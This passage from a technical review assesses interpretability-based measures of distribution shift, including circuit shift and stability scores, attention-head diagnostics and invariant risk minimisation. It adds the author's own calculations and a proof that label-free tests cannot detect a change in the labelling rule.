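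The supplement to *Inside-Out* puts this gain in perspective with results for 12 PACS tasks, in each of which models are trained on one domain and tested on another. On average, the "out" version of Dependency Depth Bias has a rank correlation of 0.90 with target accuracy, compared with 0.88 for source accuracy alone. The alignment score's headline figure on PACS is also 0.88. The new measure beats source accuracy on 10 of the 12 tasks, but usually by very little. Its advantage is clearer in the fit of a straight line, with an average R² of 0.86 against 0.77 for source accuracy (own calculations from the published plots).

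Source accuracy does so well there partly because the models differ so much in quality. Transformers without pretraining averaged 48% accuracy on source images and 20% on other domains, while those pretrained on the largest ImageNet collection averaged 97% and 68%. Almost any measure of general quality will rank the models in such a pool fairly well. In Banerjee and colleagues' pool, source accuracy reached only 0.73. A rank correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how varied the models are, and we can't directly compare figures from different pools (own observation).

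Circuit Shift Score, Peng and colleagues' second measure, is for monitoring one model after deployment. It measures the distance between the model's circuit on source data and its circuit on new data, which makes it the measure most similar to the fixed-model comparison of SHAP values. The supplement defines several versions, including the Jaccard distance between the sets of strongest connections and others that use the cosine or Spearman correlation between all the connection weights. Because both circuits come from the same network, these versions can match each connection in one circuit to the same connection in the other. Peng and colleagues report an average improvement of 34.1% over existing measures.

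In the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, Circuit Shift Score has the highest correlation of any method on PACS, but it does less well elsewhere:

| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | Error on DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency Depth Bias | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 4.48 points |
| Circuit Shift Score | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 9.97 points |
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 4.08 points |

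The last column is the average absolute difference between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points. On DomainNet, Circuit Shift Score gets the order roughly right, but its accuracy predictions are off by ten points on average. That would be a serious problem for anyone using it to trigger an alarm when accuracy falls below a threshold such as 80%.

The figures in each column come from two different tasks. Peng and colleagues use Circuit Shift Score to rank new datasets by how well a single model will do on them, and the other two measures to rank different models. The first task is the one that matters for a model already in use at a hospital, but the PACS test of it is very small. According to the supplement, the source domain is sketches, and Peng and colleagues made nine target datasets by randomly splitting each of the other three domains into three parts. A measure that ordered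 the three domains correctly but ordered the datasets within each domain at random would have an expected rank correlation of 0.90, and a random guess has a one in six chance of ordering the domains correctly (own calculation). If the 0.98 comes from this design, it is based on only three distinct domains, despite the nine datasets.

The supplement also describes broader tests. One uses microscope slides of tissue from five hospitals, with each of 34 slides serving as a separate target dataset, and another uses satellite images from different regions and years.

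Peng and colleagues calibrate circuit distance on artificially shifted images so that it can serve as a warning. They apply nine styles of distortion, such as cartoon and emboss effects, and add fog, frost, snow, blur and two kinds of noise at five levels of severity. The original images' labels still apply, so a researcher can see how large the distance is when accuracy drops. This avoids the need for labelled past environments, which are scarce, but it works only if the real shift resembles the artificial ones, and a change in how a new hospital records diagnoses would not.

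The alignment score also needs some calibration, because its values are not accuracies. A vision transformer trained with IRM and dropout has a score of 0.65 and an accuracy of 89.4%. Banerjee and colleagues must have converted scores into accuracies to obtain an error of 4.08 points, or 2.14 on PACS. They state that this error applies only to three calibrated rivals, but their table gives it for every method, and they don't explain the conversion. If they fitted it to the held-out accuracies, the low errors measure how well a curve fits known results, and a user without target labels could not expect errors as low (own observation).

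Circuit measures depend on the method used to find the circuit, just as image explanations depend on the explanation method. The supplement compares five discovery methods by how far the circuit's output departs from the full network's, averaged over circuits of every size. On ImageNet, this distance ranges from 0.10 for the best method to 0.59 for the worst, compared with 0.73 for randomly chosen circuits. If a circuit reproduces the network poorly, a change in the circuit may be weak evidence of a change in the network.

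### Circuits that survive changes to the data

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods overfit to the images used to find the circuit, so that replacing a few photographs of crocodiles with equally good ones can change the result unpredictably. This problem would undermine all these measures. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) attributes such changes to redundancy in the network, and suggests that discovery methods give a distribution of plausible circuits, with no single correct one. Two extractions could then differ for the same harmless reason that two regressions can select different blood tests from a correlated pair (own comparison).

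Anani and colleagues' remedy resembles the repeated resampling used in feature selection. They delete each image of one class with probability p, run the discovery method on the remaining images, and repeat this many times. A component of the network is "in" if the share of runs that select it is above a threshold τ, and "out" if the share that reject it is above τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the certified circuit.

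The vote comes with a guarantee. With high confidence, no decision of "in" or "out" would change after any r additions, deletions or replacements of images, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. If each run deletes 90% of the images and τ is 0.95, then r is 5. A stricter vote hardly helps, since r can't exceed 6 at that deletion rate. If each run deletes only half the images, r is 0 and there is no guarantee at all (own calculations).

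This guarantee covers chance differences in which images are sampled, but not a change of domain. Replacing 500 photographs with 500 sketches takes 500 edits, so a guarantee for five edits does not cover that change (own example). Anani and colleagues therefore tested performance under shift experimentally, using ResNets and a vision transformer on ImageNet and four shifted collections: OOD-CV, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-C. Certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate on shifted images than ordinary circuits, with up to 41% fewer neurons. In similar tests on the language model GPT-2, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and the same or higher accuracy.

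These accuracies are for the circuit alone, with the rest of the network removed. They show that a circuit found on one set of images can still recognise the same class in another, and that leaving out unstable components helps. They don't measure whether the full network's accuracy falls when its circuit changes.

Anani and colleagues also search for the circuits again on shifted data, and describe the certified ones as highly stable in structure. This stability is useful for explaining how a network recognises crocodiles, but it could be a drawback when testing for poor generalisation, because a circuit that stays the same while the network's accuracy drops gives no warning. Researchers could check this by measuring the overlap between the original and rediscovered circuits for many classes and shifts, and comparing it with the fall in the full network's accuracy in each case (own suggestion).

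## Circuit consistency and attention patterns in language models

Language models are convenient for testing circuit measures because a researcher can write any number of new questions of a chosen kind and work out the right answers. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares a model's circuits on different versions of the same task. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, train hundreds of small models and use their internal patterns on familiar inputs to predict their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

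### From subtasks to a stability number

Sun starts by splitting a task into subtasks, for example by sorting addition problems by the number of digits. The importance of a connection e in subtask s is

c_s(e) = E[L(model without e) − L(model)]

where L measures error and E is the average over the subtask's questions. Sun calls the full list of these importances a soft circuit, because it gives every connection a number instead of keeping some and dropping the rest.

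The stability of a model is the average Spearman correlation between the soft circuits of two randomly drawn subtasks. If the task can be split in several ways, stability is the lowest of these averages. The same subtask can be drawn twice, which gives a correlation of 1. With three equally likely subtasks and an average correlation of 0.6 between different ones, the stability is therefore 0.73 (own calculation).

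The circuits being compared all come from one network, so the correlation compares each connection's rank in one circuit with its rank in another, while Banerjee and colleagues' alignment score compares the shapes of the graphs. But low-ranked connections can dominate a rank correlation over a whole network, as trivial features can in a long list. The smallest network here has about 79,000 connections. If two subtasks shared the same 200 most important connections and the rest were in random order, the correlation would be only about 0.008 (own calculation).

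The method needs labels for addition and Boolean expressions, but not for open-ended responses. For addition and Boolean expressions, Sun replaces what a connection carries with what it carries on another question that has a different correct answer. The error is measured as the change in the model's predictions for each word or digit of the answer, given the correct ones before it. Both steps use correct answers. For open-ended responses, Sun uses the model's own response instead.

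### Addition, Boolean expressions and sports

For addition, Sun used Gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters. There were 64 subtasks, one for each combination of one to eight digits in the first number and one to eight in the second. Linking subtasks whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families:

- numbers of equal length;
- lengths that differ by one digit;
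- a longer first number;
- a longer second number;
- a single-digit second number.

Order doesn't affect a sum, so a model that had learned addition properly should treat a seven-digit number plus a two-digit number like a two-digit number plus a seven-digit one. Gemma used different circuits depending on whether the first or second number was longer. Tested on 1,000 problems per subtask, it was usually more accurate when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20%. Its accuracy also fell steeply between adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one, subtasks that belong to different families. Sun counts these gaps as failures to generalise.

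Circuits and accuracy therefore change at some of the same boundaries, but Sun gives no correlation between the two across the 64 subtasks. A difference between two circuits also doesn't indicate which subtask the model does worse on (own observation). In two of the families, a three-parameter curve fits the accuracies with an R² above 0.99, but each fit has only eight points, and the curve would fit most smooth declines well (own observation).

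The number of families depends on the cut-off. At 0.4 there is one, and 80% of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. Sun describes 0.6 as the point where the number rises sharply, so Sun based the cut-off on the circuits, but it is unclear whether Sun already knew the accuracies. A separate map of the circuits, which uses no cut-off, showed similar groups.

The Boolean study tested Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on expressions of up to nine words and six levels of brackets. In expressions whose only operator is "not", extra brackets never change the correct answer. Yet the model used different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them.

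Once expressions also contain "and", brackets can change the result. For example, "not (False and False)" is true, but "(not False) and False" is false. (This example is our own, because both expressions in Sun's example are true.) The circuits again differed with and without brackets, but accuracy hardly changed. Adding "or" gave the same result. Sun concludes that more stability is not always better, and that its value depends on what we know about the task.

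This is reasonable, but it makes the measure less useful as a warning. The circuits differed in one set of expressions where the model failed, and also in two others where its accuracy held steady. To interpret a changed circuit at a new hospital, someone would have to know whether the new patients call for different reasoning (own observation).

The third task was to judge whether sentences about sport are plausible. Sun tested Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering. The task had no obvious subtasks, so Sun divided the questions at random into five groups. In both models, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy and the agreement between the groups' circuits.

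Random groups differ only by chance, so this agreement is a reliability ceiling. Sun acknowledges that it measures the variance of the circuits. It doesn't measure whether the model handles a new environment. Chain-of-thought responses are longer, so each circuit may average over more words, which could make it less noisy even if the reasoning were no more consistent (own observation). The addition study has no such ceiling, so we can't tell how far a correlation of 0.6 is below the correlation between two samples of the same subtask.

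Sun tested four models on three tasks and acknowledges that this range is limited. None of the results is a prediction about a subtask that the researcher had not yet seen. Finding the circuit for eight-digit sums required eight-digit sums and their answers, which are enough to test the model directly (own observation).

### Different circuits for the same computation

A changed circuit may not mean that the model is doing anything different, because part of the change can come from the discovery method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that the method Sun uses finds significantly different circuits when researchers resample the same data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing two of the method's settings cut the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086.

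In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the copied words and symbols were in the training data. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total, from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

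The circuits for rare and common symbols had different connections, but connections found with one group also helped on the others. A core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Exchanging internal values between groups also worked. To check the method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two different rules. The same tests detected the difference in the six models where they had confirmed that the rules relied on different parts.

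So a comparison of connections can raise a false alarm. A ranking of all connections might be less sensitive to small changes than the method Bayat Makou and colleagues used, which selects connections one by one. But if two connections can replace each other, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant (own observation).

Sun anticipates the objection that two circuits may carry out the same procedure, but considers it an advantage that the measure is sensitive to this. A model with duplicate mechanisms takes longer to describe, and some theoretical guarantees of generalisation are weaker for such models. However, a weaker guarantee does not mean that the model generalises worse, and there is no sign in the copying results that it does (own assessment).

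### Predicting a rule from attention

Li and colleagues avoid the need for data from the new environment. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers and at most 153,000 parameters, to classify sequences of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit all the training data:

- the counting rule accepts a sequence if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets;
- the nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point.

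Every training sequence satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither. The test set contained 1,000 sequences, such as "())(", that satisfied only the counting rule. All the models had at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, but 66 accepted every test sequence and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 accepted a test sequence if it began with an opening bracket, although none used this shortcut on familiar data, where it would have failed.

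Li and colleagues then examined attention heads. For each position in a sequence, an attention head assigns weights to the positions it draws information from. The classification comes from the last position, so they looked at that position's weights on the brackets. In the sequence "()))", positions 3 and 4 are violations because closing brackets outnumber opening ones there. If a head's weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 perfectly separates the violations from the other positions (own example). A head is hierarchical if its weights can be separated this way on at least 80% of the sequences that contain both kinds of position, whichever kind has the higher weights.

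Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar data mostly followed the nesting rule on the test set. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head. The 96% figure somewhat overstates how well the heads predict rule-following, because only 2% of two-layer models leaned towards the counting rule (own observation).

A fairer test is to predict the rules of held-out models. The next table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random nesting model above a random non-nesting model. The attention statistics are simple summaries, such as the largest attention weight, that do not use the nesting rule. The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

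| Predictor | Random held-out models | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models trained with familiar settings, those settings are a better guide to generalisation than attention patterns are. Attention patterns are useful for models trained with new settings, because those settings are almost uninformative.

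The second experiment used 79 larger models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The cat that can swim will sleep" becomes "Will the cat that can swim sleep?" A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary would move "can" instead. The training sentences fit both rules. Here the telltale pattern was an attention head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

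Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those followed the main-clause rule. Of the models that followed the rule, 85% had the head. These figures imply that about 53 models followed the rule, including 8 of the 20 without the head. Predicting the rule from the presence of the head would be right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for guessing "main clause" for every model (own calculations). The AUROC on held-out models was 0.76, which is better than chance but modest.

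Neither test needs labels for the inputs that are unfamiliar to the model being tested. But to show that the patterns were predictive, Li and colleagues had to know how hundreds of similar models behaved on those inputs. They also had to know the candidate rules, because these determine which positions count as violations.

The researchers used the nesting rule to decide what to look for, rather than just searching for whatever correlated with the outcome. However, they defined the head types by studying the same models they later split into training and held-out groups, so a new set of models would be a stricter test (own assessment). For the question models, they varied both cut-offs widely, and models with the head still did better on average.

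### A pattern that predicts a rule and suppresses it

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket models relied on their hierarchical heads by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. The effect depended on the type of head. Models with violation-detecting heads, which always give more weight to violations, became worse at applying the nesting rule. Sign-matching heads give more weight to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. Models with these heads became better at applying the rule, even though having such a head was associated with following it.

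An invented population shows how this can happen. Suppose 50 models have learned about nesting. Forty of them have a sign-matching head and reject 80% of the test sequences, while the other ten lack it and reject 90%. Another 50 models have learned to count and reject 5%, and only two of them have the head. Models with the head then reject 76% on average and models without it reject 20%, even if removing the head from a nesting model would raise its rejection rate from 80% to 90% (own example). Li and colleagues suggest either that the head is a harmful by-product of learning about nesting, as in this example, or that it malfunctions on unfamiliar data.

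The reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on the test sequences, but predicting generalisation in advance requires classifying them on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar data switched to favouring violations on the test data. When the researchers classified heads on familiar data, removing the patterns tended to make both types of model worse at the nesting rule. The signal available in advance therefore conflicts less clearly with the causal test than the main result suggests (own observation).

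The question models showed no reversal. Removing the attention pattern from the predictive heads changed the models' use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result. The heads still predicted the question models' behaviour, although there was no sign that the models relied on them.

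A diagnostic can therefore be useful without measuring what a model relies on, just as a harmless symptom can help a doctor predict the course of an illness. But it is informative only while it remains linked to poor generalisation, and a change in how developers train their models could break that link. The fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.73 on new training settings may be an example. The diagnostic also doesn't show how to improve a model, since removing a sign-matching head would make the model look worse on this test while making it better at nesting (own assessment).

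Causal tests run only on familiar data could also easily lead a researcher to dismiss a head that may matter on unfamiliar data. Forcing attention to be uniform reduced the bracket models' accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and unfamiliar data had a correlation of 0.24.

### When causal signals predict better

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion more favourable to causal measures in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers would be wrong. Their five tasks included checking whether a price is within a range, recalling facts and answering multiple-choice questions.

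Their best method uses an internal value that earlier research has linked to the solution, such as whether a price is above the lower limit. The researcher copies this value from a new question into the model's processing of a familiar question that it answered correctly. If the output changes as it should, the value is probably correct, and so is the answer to the new question. The method needs correct answers only for the familiar questions.

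Huang and colleagues tested the method in ten shifted settings, made by changes such as adding typing errors or translating the question, and it was the best predictor in eight. When they changed the currency symbol in the price task, the method's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.907 to 0.856, while that of the model's own confidence fell from 0.793 to 0.631. However, they chose changes that lowered accuracy, so the results don't show how often the method would raise an alarm after a harmless change (own observation).

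The two studies are compatible because they predict different things. Li and colleagues compare many models trained on one task, where a by-product of learning can indicate which rule a model has learned. Huang and colleagues compare the answers of one model, and a by-product that is present for every question can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The second comparison is the relevant one for a single model already in use at a hospital (own assessment).

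None of these experiments closely resembles deployment. They change the inputs, using longer sums, reordered brackets or different currency symbols, but the rule that determines the right answer stays fixed. They therefore can't show whether internal signals would detect supervision drift, such as a new hospital recording the same diagnosis differently (own observation).

### The case for internal tests, and larger models

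The broader argument for this research is that ordinary tests find only the failures someone has thought to test for. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. If a researcher found that the model's internal features for profession and gender were entangled, they could write test sentences about female doctors before anyone had noticed a bias. An internal signal used this way helps researchers decide which labelled cases to collect, and it can be useful even if it is often wrong (own assessment).

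This position paper reports no new experiments. It argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four families of methods it rates meets all three conditions, and attention meets none. The bracket and question experiments are evidence against attention's rating on prediction, at least for small models.

Neither Sun's study nor that of Li and colleagues appears to have been directly replicated on larger models. The closest follow-up is *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), which finds a circuit on sums written in numerals and measures how much the model uses it when the same sums are written in words. When a model did not use the numeral circuit, it almost always failed, but using the circuit did not guarantee success. The circuit measure also predicted generalisation at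 least as well as classifiers trained on thousands of examples. This is stronger support than Sun's case studies because it concerns individual problems, though only in arithmetic.

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. They plan to use at least eight leading models and 180 problems, 30 of which will be kept private for the final test. In early trials on one 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used the model's internal representations was right 58% of the time and one that used the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Circuit and attention measures would have to beat 69% to justify the extra computation (own assessment).

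## When feature reliance is stable and prediction still fails

A change in explanations can raise a false alarm about a model that still works. Missed failures are harder to prevent, because a label-free test uses only the model and the new inputs. If neither changes, the test gives the same result, even if every prediction has become wrong.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose an input x is +1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half. In the source environment y = x, and the model has learned f(x) = x. The target environment has the same mix of inputs, but its labels could follow either of two rules. In World 1, y = x and the model's accuracy is 100%. In World 2, y = −x and its accuracy is 0%.

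Any label-free statistic is some function

T(f, S, x₁, …, xₙ)

of the model f, the labelled source data S and n unlabelled target inputs. The model and the source data are the same in both worlds, and the target inputs have the same distribution. T therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, whatever the function is. It could use SHAP values, attention patterns, circuits or the model's confidence, and n could be in the billions.

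So an alarm goes off with the same probability in World 1 and World 2. The chance of missing the failure and the chance of a false alarm therefore add up to 1, as with a coin toss. Similarly, a label-free estimate of accuracy must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the worlds (own proof).

The argument also holds in less extreme cases. In any yes-or-no task, reversing every target label changes a model's accuracy from a to 1 − a without changing the inputs. Reversing a random tenth of the labels lowers a perfect model's accuracy to 90%, also with no change to the inputs (own observation).

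Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, express the distinction in bits. If t records whether a case comes from the source or the target, then

I(x, y; t) = I(x; t) + I(y; t | x)

The left side measures how much information a labelled case gives about its environment. The right side splits this into a part due to the inputs and a part due to P(y | x). With equal numbers of cases from the source and World 2, the first part is 0 and the second is 1 bit, the maximum (own calculation).

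Federici and colleagues also prove that the second part sets a minimum for the sum of a model's errors, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in the two environments. Here the minimum is 2 bits, and a model reaches it only by giving both labels a probability of one half in every case (own calculation). No training method could produce a model that does well in both the source and World 2.

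### Assumptions that rule out the second world

The simplest assumption is covariate shift, which excludes World 2 by definition. The theorem in the CRISPR study relies on it. Federici and colleagues note that, even under covariate shift, training gives no guarantee about inputs that never occur in the source data.

Decker and colleagues assume approximate label preservation when they estimate a model's loss, but this assumption alone does not exclude World 2. World 2 satisfies it perfectly if the transformation is T(x) = −x, as when a technician has connected a sensor backwards. Each case keeps its label and only the sign of the reading changes. To exclude World 2, the researcher must also assume that T is the matching that Decker and colleagues' method finds. Optimal transport would match every input here to itself (own observation).

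Another possibility is to know that one feature's relationship with the outcome is stable and use it as a reference. Arjovsky gives a useful example with two inputs:

x₁ = a standard normal variable

y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = βy + noise

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, and β differs between environments. Suppose β is 10 in the source and −10 in the target. The best source model predicts (x₁ + 10x₂)/101. Its mean squared error rises from 0.01 in the source to 7.9 in the target, where always predicting the average would give 2. But each input's marginal distribution is the same in both environments, so the frozen model's mean absolute interventional SHAP values don't change.

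The correlation between the two inputs changes from 0.71 to −0.71 (own calculations). Someone who knows that y always rises with x₁ can infer, without any labels, that x₂ now falls as y rises. But the knowledge about x₁ has to come from outside the unlabelled data.

People who use these tests usually rely on a looser assumption, that changes in P(y | x) tend to come with changes in P(x). For example, a new hospital may well have both different patients and different record-keeping. A label-free statistic can then predict failure, but only to the extent that this association holds at the next hospital, and checking whether it held in the past requires labels (own assessment).

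### Equal magnitudes with opposite signs

Refitting a model in the target domain uses labels, so the two-worlds proof doesn't apply. However, the stability statistic can still discard the information in those labels. For example, a linear regression has a coefficient of +1 in World 1 and −1 in World 2, so a statistic that uses only the coefficient's magnitude is the same in both.

With a second feature, we can calculate the usual statistics. Suppose the rule changes from y = 2x₁ + x₂ to y = −2x₁ − x₂. The normalised coefficient magnitudes are (0.67, 0.33) in both environments, so their rank correlation and cosine similarity are 1 and their total variation distance is 0. A researcher would report perfect agreement, even though the source model now predicts the wrong sign in every case (own example).

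Changing the importance measure doesn't necessarily help. Shuffling x increases the error of the model that learned y = x as much as that of the model that learned y = −x, so their permutation importances are equal. Impurity-based importances and mean absolute SHAP values also ignore direction. Keeping the signs solves the problem for linear models, where the cosine similarity becomes −1. In a nonlinear model, a feature may raise some predictions and lower others, so it is safer to give both models the same inputs and compare their predictions (own suggestion).

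### A background that never varies

A misleading feature can also keep the same sign and strength in every sampled environment. Arjovsky describes a classifier trained on photographs of cows, mostly on green pasture, and camels, mostly in deserts. It learns to label green pictures as cows and misclassifies cows at the beach. He imagines two training environments, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other.

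Suppose cows and camels are equally common, camels are on sand as often as cows are on grass, and an animal's shape is clear enough to identify it 85% of the time. The last column gives accuracy in a new environment where only 10% of the animals are on their usual background. I calculated all the figures.

| Feature used | First environment | Second environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
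| Background, usual for 80% and then 90% | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Background, usual for 90% in both | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In the first row, the probability that an animal on grass is a cow rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A researcher looking for stable relationships would notice this and reject the background as a feature.

In the second row, models refitted in the two environments would give the background the same importance with the same sign, so comparing importances would reveal no problem. The background is also a better clue than shape, so the best classifier that uses both features follows the background whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy in the new environment is 10%.

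A fixed-model comparison would not detect the failure either. Half of the new photographs still have green backgrounds and half have sandy ones, so a model that uses only the background has the same distribution of predictions and SHAP values as before. The combination of shape and background has changed, but this does not affect the explanations of a model that ignores shape (own observation).

Even when a relationship varies, the way researchers process importances can hide the change. Arjovsky's example with x₁ and x₂ has two training environments, with β equal to 10 and 20. The best coefficient for x₂ is about 0.099 in the first and 0.050 in the second. But if the researcher standardises each feature separately in each environment, x₂ has 99.3% of the total importance in the first and 99.8% in the second (own calculations).

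Minimising the worst error among the training environments doesn't help either. Arjovsky shows that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of their errors. x₂ is the better predictor in both environments, so the model still relies on it and fails badly if β later turns negative.

### Why models use the background when shape is enough

In the table, the background can be a better clue than shape, so it makes sense for a model to use it. But in the original thought experiment, shape identifies every animal, and a classifier with unlimited data would need nothing else. To explain why models rely on the background even then, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) prove in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that two properties of the training data can make linear classifiers do so.

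One cause of failure is geometric. After very long training on separable data, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training case an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose cows have positive shape scores and camels are their mirror image. Many cows are on grass, and the lowest shape score among them is 0.2. Only a few are on sand, and since a small group is less likely to include a hard case, the lowest shape score among them is 1.

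To give every case a score of at least 1, a classifier using shape alone would need a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. If we code grass as +1 and sand as −1, a shape weight of 1.67 and a background weight of 0.67 also meet this requirement. Their combined size, the square root of the sum of squares, is 1.8 rather than 5, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It would then give a cow with a shape score of 0.2 on sand a total of −0.33 and classify it as a camel (own example).

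For the general result, Nagarajan and colleagues compare two classifiers that use only shape. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, such as cows on sand, divided by the size needed for all the cases. The background weight w in the max-margin classifier then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are very rare, r is close to 0 and w is close to 1 or higher, which is large enough to reverse the classification of a borderline case. When r is 1, w is 0.

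The other cause is statistical. Suppose every cow has a shape score of 1 and every camel −1, so there are no difficult cases, and the background matches the animal with probability p. The max-margin classifier now ignores the background, but gradient descent approaches it very slowly. Its first steps add 2p − 1 to the background weight for every 1 they add to the shape weight, or 0.8 if p is 0.9. Later steps are too small to correct this quickly, and the background's relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving the influence it has at step 1,000 would take until about step 1,000,000 (own calculation).

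To check this in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, adding a misleading feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no information about the objects, but networks trained on the larger set relied more on the misleading feature.

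Neither cause requires any difference between environments. If cows are on grass equally often in two countries, classifiers trained in each will probably rely on grass to a similar degree, so their agreement is no evidence that they have learned to recognise cows (own inference).

### What invariant prediction guarantees

Invariant prediction, which looks for stable relationships between features and the outcome, would reject the background in the 80% and 90% environments. In the best case, the features it keeps are causes of the outcome. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) states that a model based on causes minimises the worst error under arbitrary changes in the observed inputs.

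That guarantee requires researchers to observe every factor that affects the outcome and might change. Suppose age affects both blood pressure and survival, but nobody recorded age. The relationship between blood pressure and survival can then differ between young and old populations, even if the disease works the same way in both (own example).

Bellot and van der Schaar propose a method that allows for such hidden factors, called Derivative Invariant Risk Minimization (DIRM). It minimises the average error plus a penalty on differences between environments in the error's gradient, which measures how the error changes when the weights change. Their theorem covers any new environment that is a combination of the training environments,

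P = Σ αₑ Pₑ

where the weights αₑ add up to 1 and none is below −η. Negative weights let the guarantee extend beyond the environments sampled, but only in directions in which they already differ.

In the cow example, with training environments at 80% and 90%, weights of 8 and −7 give 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, so the guarantee can cover the new environment if η is at least 7. A larger η loosens the bound, because with n training environments the theorem multiplies any remaining difference between their gradients by a factor that includes 1 + nη, which is 15 here. If both training environments are at 90%, every combination is also at 90%, and no value of η is large enough (own calculations).

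Adding more environments doesn't solve this by itself. Photographs from fifty countries are no better than photographs from one if 90% of the cows are on grass in every country. The earlier algorithm by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen is at least cautious. It selects only features that belong to every set that passes its test. When the environments are identical, the empty set also passes, so the algorithm selects nothing (own observation).

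A chest X-ray experiment in the same paper closely resembles the cow problem. Bellot and van der Schaar built two training sets in which 90% and 80% of the pneumonia images came from the US National Institutes of Health and the rest from a hospital in Guangzhou. In the test set, only 10% came from the American source. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 52.7%, barely better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. DIRM improved this to 63.1%, but that was still far below its 84.4% accuracy on the training data.

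The result also depended on when Bellot and van der Schaar increased the weight of the penalty. It was 54.1% when they did so after 2 passes through the data, 63.8% after 6 and 58.2% after 12. They acknowledge that having to choose the timing in advance could be a serious limitation.

DIRM gained little or nothing over ordinary training (ERM) on standard image benchmarks. It reached 84.6% on PACS, compared with 85.6% for ERM, and 68.4% on Office-Home, compared with 67.9%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) did worse than ERM on both, at 84.3% and 66.7%. This is a reason to doubt that IRM's lead in the circuit study by Banerjee and colleagues would hold elsewhere, although the two studies trained their networks differently (own comparison).

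### More reproducible features in heart-failure studies

Bellot and van der Schaar also tested whether training for robustness makes the selected features more reproducible. They used MAGGIC, a collection of 33 studies (30 according to the appendix) covering 39,372 patients with heart failure. In each of 100 runs, they drew two studies at random, trained a model to predict three-year survival, and listed the ten most important of 33 variables.

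With DIRM, about six variables appeared in the top ten in 80 of the 100 runs, compared with about four for ordinary logistic regression. Both results are far above chance. If the top-ten lists were random, each variable would appear in about 30 of them, and it would be practically impossible for any to reach 80 (own calculation).

The comparison favoured DIRM, though, because its variables counted only if their weights stayed clearly away from zero at every penalty strength between 0 and 1, while ordinary regression had no such filter. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the filter (own observation). The researchers also ranked variables by the magnitude of their weights, so a variable whose effect reversed between pairs of studies would count as reproduced.

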